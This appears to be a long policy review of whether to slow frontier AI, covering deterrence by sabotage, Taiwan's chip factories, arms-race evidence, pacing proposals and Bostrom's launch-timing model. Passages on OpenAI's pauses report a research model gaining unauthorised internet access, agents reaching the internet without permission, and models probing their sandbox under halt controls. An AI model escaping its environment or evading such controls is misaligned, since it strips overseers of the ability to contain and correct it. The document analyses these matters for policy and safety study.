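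The argument for deterrence starts from a commitment problem. A state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm all the others, and its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one state such power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage would be feasible because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try for dominance.

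To make deterrence stable, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to warn each other which projects would provoke a response, and to agree on a series of increasingly severe measures. They also want inspections of data centres, perhaps with AI's help. Their main example of a project worth disrupting is a large group of AI systems that design their own successors without human involvement.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the proposal's threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow a determined rival and force it to spend money on protection. Mueller also objects that a state losing the race might willingly accept damage to both sides' AI industries, since it has less to lose.

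In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot easily see how far along their rivals are, so a government might attack too late or attack a harmless project. David Abecassis fears that the final advance could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months to years, and hope inspections would let states set earlier warning lines. They also argue that sudden breakthroughs and poor information would make a race for superintelligence dangerous with or without their proposal.

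In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because it works by disrupting a project before it succeeds. That is fair, but the country under attack may retaliate anyway. Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear weapons would discourage large strikes on data centres but not small or deniable sabotage.

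The risk of escalation grows if data centres become better protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if companies made their projects resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only a threat of missile strikes would remain. A government would find missile strikes on its territory much harder to ignore than a corrupted training run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect sabotage to slow AI rather than stop it, so even successful deterrence would delay some medical benefits.

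Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States should instead make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not require anyone to win the race or slow it down.

### Taiwan's chip factories

Factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC's, make most of the advanced chips that AI companies use. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026), in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, argues that AI has raised the island's importance more for the United States than for China. Xi Jinping wanted unification long before the AI race began. In 2026 Chinese regulators were considering barring Chinese companies from using foreign factories to make advanced chips, which would make little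 sense if Xi's main aim were to seize Taiwan's factories.

American companies are becoming more dependent on Taiwan. Nvidia's newest system relies on 150 suppliers there, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first custom chip. President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new American factories will make a real difference before the competition reaches its decisive stage.

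A higher American stake in Taiwan's chip factories might make China less likely to attack, if China were sure the United States would fight for them. But if China attacked anyway, the fighting would be more likely to become a war between two nuclear powers. Because China is trying to do without Taiwanese chips, a war that destroyed the factories could eventually set back American AI more than Chinese AI.

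Faster AI development probably raises demand for these chips before other countries can make enough of them. A slowdown would give companies more time to build factories outside Taiwan, but the United States might be less willing to defend Taiwan if it needed the island less. In May 2026 Xi warned Trump that mishandling the Taiwan question could lead to conflict, and called it the most important issue between their countries.

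### Less time to correct mistakes

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says officials found the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) adds that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and that the incident happened in the spring.

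A boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic crisis. Still, the analyst relied on a false AI answer, and others caught the error in time. Delaying the next model would not have prevented the mistake, since the analyst used an existing system, and a better model might have identified the cargo correctly. The pace of AI development matters more if competition pushes armies to adopt AI before they learn to check it.

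Miles Brundage, another contributor to the 2025 collection, worries about a "flash war", named after the sudden stock market crash of May 2010. Automated systems on both sides would respond to each other so quickly that the conflict would escalate before any leader understood it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that automated systems, people with incomplete information and pressure to respond could cause escalation even if no AI decides to attack.

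The worst case is nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race may encourage states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision, and think the idea might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but other nuclear states might not accept this rule.

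Mueller is less worried, because he finds strong historical evidence that leaders start wars deliberately rather than by accident. But that evidence comes from a time when people made the decisions, so it is less reassuring about weapons that fire without human approval.

### Did earlier arms races lead to wars?

Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) is the best-known evidence that arms races lead to war. Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars (82 per cent), compared with three of the other 71 (4 per cent).

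Critics objected that Wallace had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), Paul Diehl measured arms races and counted disputes differently, which gave him 86 disputes. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a joint military build-up became wars (25 per cent), compared with ten of the other 74 (14 per cent). With so few wars, the difference could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 13 wars had no arms race before them.

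Later researchers found more support for a link between arms races and war. Susan Sample found that mutual military build-ups made war between major powers more likely before 1945, but she found little sign of this in the nuclear age. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), studied rival states from 1816 to 1993, including those not already in a dispute, and found that arms races between them were followed by more disputes and wars.

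None of these studies can fully separate cause from effect. States buy weapons because they expect to fight, so an arms race may be a sign of a coming war rather than its cause. Limiting the comparison to rivals helps, because those countries already distrust each other, but countries in more dangerous rivalries probably arm faster.

The studies also measure military spending or forces, while private companies pay for most AI development, largely for profit. AI may be more destabilising in one respect, because its strength is hard to measure. Two governments can agree roughly on how many missiles each has, but Rendall and colleagues expect them to disagree much more about the military value of their AI, so both could enter a war expecting to win.

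### How likely is a great-power war, and how many would it kill?

The great powers have fought two world wars in the 126 years since 1900, a rate that would imply about a 15 per cent chance of another in any ten years. The absence of one since 1945 does not prove that the risk has fallen, because at that rate a gap of 81 years would still occur about a quarter of the time. Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) and calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could confirm a real change statistically.

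Forecasters usually give lower figures for the worst wars. A survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024 asked 110 experts and 41 experienced forecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median forecaster 1 per cent, or roughly 2.4 and 0.5 per cent per decade if the risk is steady. For its *Global Foresight 2025*, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked 357 strategists about the broader risk of another world war. About 40 per cent of them thought one was likely within ten years, but that is a share of respondents, not an estimate of the probability.

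Estimates of the death toll vary even more than estimates of the probability of war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran a war game of a non-nuclear Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In a typical run, about 3,200 American troops died in the first three weeks. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cause more than 5 billion deaths from starvation, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so a nuclear war with China would probably kill fewer people.

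If a change in the pace of AI raised the yearly chance of a war that would kill 75 million people by 0.1 percentage points, expected deaths would rise by 75,000 a year, or about 750,000 over a decade. That is more than the low estimate of 0.6 million deaths from a one-year delay in medicine. The table shows how much a one-year slowdown would need to lower the chance of war over ten years to prevent as many deaths as it caused by delaying medicine.

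| Deaths in the war | Needed fall, if slower medicine costs 0.6 million lives | Needed fall, if it costs 2.4 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 percentage points | Impossible |
| 20 million | 3 points | 12 points |
| 75 million | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 1 billion | 0.06 points | 0.24 points |

The slowdown would have to cut the risk of a war that killed 75 million people by at least 0.8 percentage points to be justified on those grounds. That is a third of the 2.4 per cent ten-year risk estimated by nuclear experts, and more than the entire 0.5 per cent risk estimated by experienced forecasters. Someone who agrees with the forecasters would need to expect a much deadlier war for fear of war alone to justify the slowdown.

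No published study appears to measure how much the pace of AI development changes the chance of war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out variables that affect the risk of preventive war, but converting these into a percentage would still require a guess. It is also disputed whether faster development raises or lowers the chance of war.

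### Could faster AI prevent a war?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the 2025 collection that a faster race could be safer. She thinks the danger is greatest in the period before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals can do, and compares it with 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten that period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions, and to avoid misreading each other.

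Kreps's argument depends on states being able to observe each other's progress, at least through test results and how much computing power they use. Brundage replies that competition makes companies and governments cut corners, which also makes openness less likely. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes within a few years, as Amodei expects, governments have much less time to build the arrangements that would make the fast race she describes safe.

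AI might directly reduce some causes of war. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race, accept that AI could monitor arms control agreements and let states bind themselves to promises, which would weaken the commitment problem. Fearon thinks AI may help defenders more than attackers in ordinary warfare, since invading troops must cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. Constant cyberattacks could also make generals less sure that a complicated invasion would work. None of these benefits has yet been tested in a crisis between great powers.

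A clear lead by one country might also keep the peace. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992), a study of pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, found that war was less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger, though several other factors, such as sharing a border, mattered more. But those leads already existed, and the commitment problem concerns a lead that is still growing. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

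A slowdown by only one country would also shift power. The American lead in AI is probably a matter of months, and it seemed to narrow in July 2026 when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. If the United States stopped for a year and China did not, China could overtake it. American leaders might then fear becoming weaker, and Chinese leaders might act more boldly toward Taiwan. Both governments therefore have reason to prefer a joint slowdown and to want proof that the other is keeping to it.

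The American and Chinese governments sent mixed signals in 2026. They agreed in May on the importance of AI safety measures and planned their first official talks on AI for September. That September, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint to win could lead China to start racing too.

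## What would a slowdown delay, and what would it prevent?

Even a slowdown that every country joined would leave doctors and criminals with the AI tools they already have. How many deaths it would cause depends on how heavily medicine relies on new frontier models, and how many lives it would save depends on which harms people would use the extra time to prevent.

### Could medicine keep its pace?

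Wider use of existing models could make up for some of the health gains lost to a slowdown. If half of AI's health gains over the next decade would come from hospitals and laboratories learning to use today's models, and half from models not yet built, a slowdown would delay only the second half. It might even speed up the first, because scientists who expect a much better model within months have little reason to adapt to the current one. But today's models have limits that practice using them cannot remove. Models from 2026 avoid several mistakes that 2025 models made when coaching novices in a laboratory, and a slowdown would delay further improvements of that kind.

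Specialised systems could also keep improving if a government restricted only the largest general-purpose training runs. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about eleven days on 128 processor cores, a tiny job by the standards of frontier models. However, researchers increasingly use the two kinds of AI together. In OpenAI's protein experiments, general-purpose models reasoned about the designs while specialised ones helped supply the sequences, so a slowdown would hold back part of that work.

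Faster clinical trials could make up for the whole delay. Suppose a one-year slowdown makes a drug nine months late, while new rules for trials bring it forward by 18 months. Patients then get the drug nine months sooner than they would with fast AI and today's rules, but nine months later than they would with fast AI and the new rules. Better trial rules save lives at any pace of AI development, so they reduce the harm of a slowdown only if governments would not have adopted them without it.

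Emma Pierson, the AI professor with a high inherited risk of cancer, accepted a delay for herself in her June 2026 Atlantic essay, partly because she doubts that a cure will come soon. A rough calculation helps explain why someone in her position might prefer to wait. Suppose a woman with such a mutation has a 2 per cent chance of developing breast cancer each year, and AI would lead to a drug that prevents it. If a one-year slowdown delays the drug by two to nine months, her chance of getting cancer rises by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Her chance of dying rises by less, because doctors can cure many breast cancers and she can have frequent scans or preventive surgery in the meantime.

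People with a fast, untreatable disease stand to lose much more from a slowdown. Patients with ALS usually die within two to five years of their first symptoms, so with a nine-month delay, some of them could die before a treatment arrives. Häggström objects that AI companies risk people's lives without their consent, but a slowdown would also impose a risk on patients who had not agreed to it.

Three months after Pierson's essay, her former mentor Amodei called for a slower pace, though he still expected cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. They disagree about how soon AI will help patients, but both want frontier AI to advance more slowly.

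### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's compliance. In a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised evaluators the same access.

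Amodei had argued earlier that even a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. His two reasons for changing his position were the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If so, Anthropic could halve its pace and still improve its models about as fast as it would without that help.

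The extra time is meant mainly for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, which gives researchers something to study. Amodei also wants time for public debate. The Institute for Progress' *should we pace ai self improvement* opens with another possible use, better security around biological laboratories.

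Under pacing, unlike a halt, companies would keep training stronger models. They would take longer to make each one safe, and outsiders would check the results. Amodei expects progress to still seem fast.

In November, Amodei outlined a US law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models.
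- Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- The government could block the training or use of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. This rule would harm patients less than delaying the model's release, because a drug company could still use the model during the wait.

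Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work falls behind. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the programs that detect misuse. The release pause affects medicine most directly, because outside hospitals and laboratories cannot use an unreleased model.

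### How much delay would these measures cause?

Critics who favour caution think Anthropic has done far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the company has slowed from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when it should stop the car. If AI goes through six more generations after self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each would total only 12 weeks.

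The delay could be even shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can use older models while they wait. Lifland reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up further AI progress. The last column below converts these delays into additional deaths, using the earlier estimate that a one-year slowdown would lead to 0.6 to 2.4 million more deaths over the decade and assuming that additional deaths are proportional to the length of the delay.

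| Measure | Estimated delay to advanced AI | Deaths over ten years from slower medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | 3,000 to 20,000 |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 4 weeks | 50,000 to 180,000 |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | 3.5 to 5 months | 180,000 to 1 million |

The first row shows the delay to dangerous capabilities, and the others show the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The six-week postponement has a small effect because Anthropic continues its other research. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they recur with every new model, so the lost time accumulates. All the delays are medians of very wide ranges. The longest wait would have the effect shown only if it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

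These estimates don't subtract the lives the measures might save. A 14-day wait would need to prevent an expected 50,000 to 180,000 deaths to offset the deaths it causes. That would require lowering the chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people by 2 to 7 percentage points, which is more than AI is forecast to add in any one year. Preventing epidemics caused by misuse is therefore a poor reason for this measure, especially since a terrorist would not use the model to do AI research. The better reason is that losing control of a self-improving system could kill far more people.

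Lifland supports the waiting periods but wants longer ones. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on officials to judge whether each model is safe enough, because methods for measuring these risks are still too weak to prevent disputes. A cap would also let companies use their remaining chips for other work, including medicine.

### What changed during OpenAI's pauses?

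OpenAI twice stopped part of its work in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI described the changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for ways out of the closed environment so that staff can fix them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company must now review a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It has begun to write safety cases, which set out the evidence that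 a system is safe enough for a given use.

These controls address real failures, because agents had reached the internet without permission before the Hugging Face attack. They would not have solved every problem in that case, though. The staff on call in June saw no need to stop the run, so a fast way to stop it would not have helped. The August pause also did not prevent the breach in September. A company therefore needs to use a pause to fix the right faults, and it may not yet know what they are.

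The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total and probably did patients very little harm, because people could still use the models OpenAI had already released and other companies kept working. Anthropic reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues during its delay, but we can't tell from that number how many were serious or how many it would have fixed without the delay.

### Could a slowdown backfire?

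Bostrom warns that a pause might push AI work towards less careful developers or into military projects. Progress might also build up during the pause and then arrive in a sudden jump, or the pause might become permanent. In each case, people would lose some of AI's benefits without avoiding its harms, or lose the benefits for much longer than intended.

The shift of AI work to less careful developers is the most immediate problem for the United States, whose lead over China is probably a matter of months. A 60- to 90-day waiting period could use up most of that lead unless Chinese companies adopted one too. Amodei wants export controls to protect the lead while the two governments talk, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it is large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks a purely American slowdown cannot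 last long enough, so he wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

A single company could make a similar offer to its rivals. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its research on stronger models, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes if no one else follows. Patients would lose little if the attempt failed, because the pause would last only a limited time. Irving admits that this conditional pause may be harder to get from a company than a simple one, because managers would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals were responding.

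Military development might be worse for patients than an ordinary race. Armed forces could keep their best models secret, so drug companies would lose access to them while the danger of an arms race remained. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, raises the related worry that international controls could concentrate power and bring AI development under fewer organisations. Countries that wanted to approve new models together might also have to share secret algorithms.

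A pause on large training runs could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a company that waited two years would have 16 times as much when it resumed. Society would then have to adapt within months to changes that might otherwise have taken years, and many people could lose their jobs at the same time. Governments could reduce the problem by also limiting chip production. Carlsmith notes that AI companies depend on a narrow supply chain for computing power, but warns that algorithms are much harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, even a small number of hidden chips becomes more dangerous. Waiting periods should cause a smaller jump than a complete stop, because companies keep training and releasing models.

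### Would a pause ever end?

The blog post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period with little money or progress. On this view, investment drives much of the current pace and would be hard to attract again once investors lost confidence. Even a 5 per cent chance that a six-month pause turns into a 20-year winter would raise the expected delay to about a year and a half, three times the planned length.

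Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replies that people would probably restart. Both outcomes have happened before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous they were. Scientists resumed the work under safety rules within about two years, and the FDA approved insulin made with the technique in 1982. But American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for three decades after 1978, although no law forbade it. High costs and weak demand for electricity were major reasons, along with fear of accidents.

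AI looks more like the first case because many companies and governments want it badly. It could become more like the second if it stayed expensive and a long pause cut off the revenue that pays for it. So far, modest delays have not frightened investors. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the postponement, though one day's trading is weak evidence and other news may have contributed.

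Carlsmith thinks the case for being able to slow down is stronger than the case for any particular slowdown. If researchers find that the next generation of AI would probably kill everyone, a world without that ability has no good response. Governments could prepare by learning to track chips and verify agreements, which would have almost no effect on patients until someone used those powers. He thinks countries would find it harder to agree on when it is safe to continue than to stop together. This matters for Grace's reply, because a pause is more likely to end if the countries involved have agreed beforehand what would count as safe enough.

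### Could pacing bring the benefits sooner?

Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A careful pace could bring the benefits of AI sooner if it prevented an accident that would otherwise stop development for years.

Gene therapy suffered a setback in 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA suspended the university's gene therapy trials, and investors lost interest in the field. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. The death explains only part of the wait, because the technique had scientific problems that would have taken time to solve anyway.

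Suppose AI companies would need five years if they race, or six if they pace themselves, to develop a system that greatly speeds up medicine. Suppose also that a serious accident on the way would lead governments to stop the work for five years. If the chance of this is 30 per cent with racing and 5 per cent with pacing, the system arrives after 6.5 years on average with racing and after 6.25 years with pacing. On grounds of speed alone, a one-year delay is justified if it cuts the chance of a five-year stop by at least 20 percentage points, and here it cuts it by 25. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, which might delay advanced AI by about four weeks, a cut of about 1.5 points would be enough.

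## How much risk of catastrophe could longer lives justify?

Slowing AI gives researchers more time to prevent a catastrophe, but people keep dying in the meantime. In a February 2026 paper, Bostrom calculates how much risk longer lives would justify and how long to wait for the risk to fall. He counts only people who are already alive, which many critics reject on moral grounds. Below, a catastrophe means that AI kills everyone, and a launch means putting superintelligence to full use.

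He thinks humanity is more like the heart patient in his surgery analogy than a player of Russian roulette, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, while a patient who refuses surgery is still ill. The best date for the operation depends on how fast the disease is killing the patient, how many years success would add, and how soon a better surgeon might be available. The model includes a counterpart to each of these factors.

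### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model has two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year in rich countries. If it never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

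If x is the probability of catastrophe, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below the break-even risk of 97 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch left people with an average of L years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/L.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Years gained | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
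| 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 44 | 4 | 9% |
| 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 120 | 80 | 67% |
| 1,400 | 1,360 | 97% |

The 20-year gain is Bostrom's example of a world where medicine improves but people still age. The 80-year gain roughly matches Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan, which would leave a 30-year-old with 120 more years. Global life expectancy has risen by about 3.7 years a decade since 1950, so a four-year gain would equal about an extra decade of ordinary progress.

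The break-even risk is higher if AI also makes life better. If people gained 20 years and every year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the break-even risk would be 67 per cent instead of 33.

In reply to a reader, Bostrom wrote that he had chosen 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily and that calling a 97 per cent risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it compares launching superintelligence with just one alternative, giving it up for ever.

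### How long to wait

In the second version, people choose the launch date. Before the launch, everyone faces the same mortality hazard, m0 = 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. After a successful launch it falls to m1 = 1/1,400. The probability of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls continuously at rate r as safety work advances. A fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to r = 0.105.

If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live

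E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The delay that makes E(t) largest is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the calculated delay is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about 0.7 years for an initial risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50 per cent.

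The formula implies launching when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). With 10 per cent progress a year, that threshold is 18.6 per cent. At that point, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are then equal, and any further delay loses more life than it saves.

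| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who re-ran the model found the error in Bostrom's table, and the formula also gives 31.

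The best launch date comes early when safety work is either very fast or very slow. If it at least halves the risk every year, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. If it lowers the risk by only 1 per cent a year, a year's wait cuts a 50 per cent risk to 49.5 per cent while 2.5 per cent of people die. The best delay is longest at intermediate speeds, where the risk falls fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but takes many years to become small.

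Another reader worried that the launch would never happen, because re-running the model a year later would give the same delay again. That would be true only if safety work had stopped. Otherwise the risk would have fallen, and the remaining delay would be a year shorter.

Nobody has measured how fast safety work lowers the risk. Gan's model of a single laboratory assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, a relative fall of 47 per cent, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same figures. If the risk kept falling at that rate, Bostrom's formula would give a delay of 4.8 years, but later years of research might achieve less than the first.

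Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021. It compares the one-time risk of launching superintelligence with the yearly chance that something else, such as an engineered disease, wipes out humanity first. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to m/(m + r), where m is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and r is the yearly rate at which the risk from AI falls. If m is 0.1 per cent and r is 10 per cent, that level is about 1 per cent.

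Bostrom's rule has nearly the same form, but he uses each person's yearly chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5 per cent. That is 25 times the corresponding rate in the other rule, and it raises the highest acceptable risk at launch from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

### Impatience, quality of life and caution

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400 years then count as only 33 and the 40 years as 18, so the break-even risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

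Bostrom adds such factors one at a time. The table shows the best delay when risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
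| Each extra year of life is worth less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay because it reduces the value of the longer lives gained after the launch. Better quality of life after the launch shortens the delay, because people go without it while they wait. But even if life after the launch were ten times as good, the best delay starting from a 50 per cent risk would still be 4.1 years, because a catastrophe would prevent people from enjoying that life.

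The last row covers people who dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He bases his level of risk aversion on studies of how patients value extra years of life. At that level, a person would accept the gamble if the chance of success were above about 60 per cent.

Many people would want much better odds. Suppose someone would gamble on doubling their remaining life only if the chance of success were at least 90 per cent. If we apply the same kind of curve to the choice between launching now and never, their break-even risk is about 42 per cent instead of 97, or about 8 per cent if they also discount future years by 3 per cent. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results, but his conclusion holds only for the range of preferences he tried.

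### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the finished system exists, so another version of the model lets the pace of that work vary. In one of his scenarios, the system is ready in five years, and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 10 per cent a year for the next five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

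If the risk is 20 per cent today, the best pause after the system is ready is 3.6 months, by which time the risk is about 8 per cent. If it is 50 per cent today, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the remaining risk is about 15 per cent.

He then also lets people choose how soon the system is ready. In the same scenario with a 20 per cent initial risk, the best plan is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready. This result is the model's main support for acceleration, and it explains the advice "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With an initial risk of 80 per cent, speeding up no longer helps, and the best plan is to launch three years after the system is ready on the original timetable.

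The plan works only if the builders stop for those 1.3 years. A company that has raced to be first may have rivals a few months behind, and Bostrom says that the leading developer's margin is small. If the company launches without pausing, the risk is still 20 per cent. On the default timetable, the risk would have fallen to about 12 per cent by the time the system was ready, so rushing would have made the launch more dangerous.

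The final version adds safety tests and drops the assumption that people know how dangerous the system is when it is ready. Instead, they consider seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20 per cent of the time. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it fails.

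In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results justify launching sooner.

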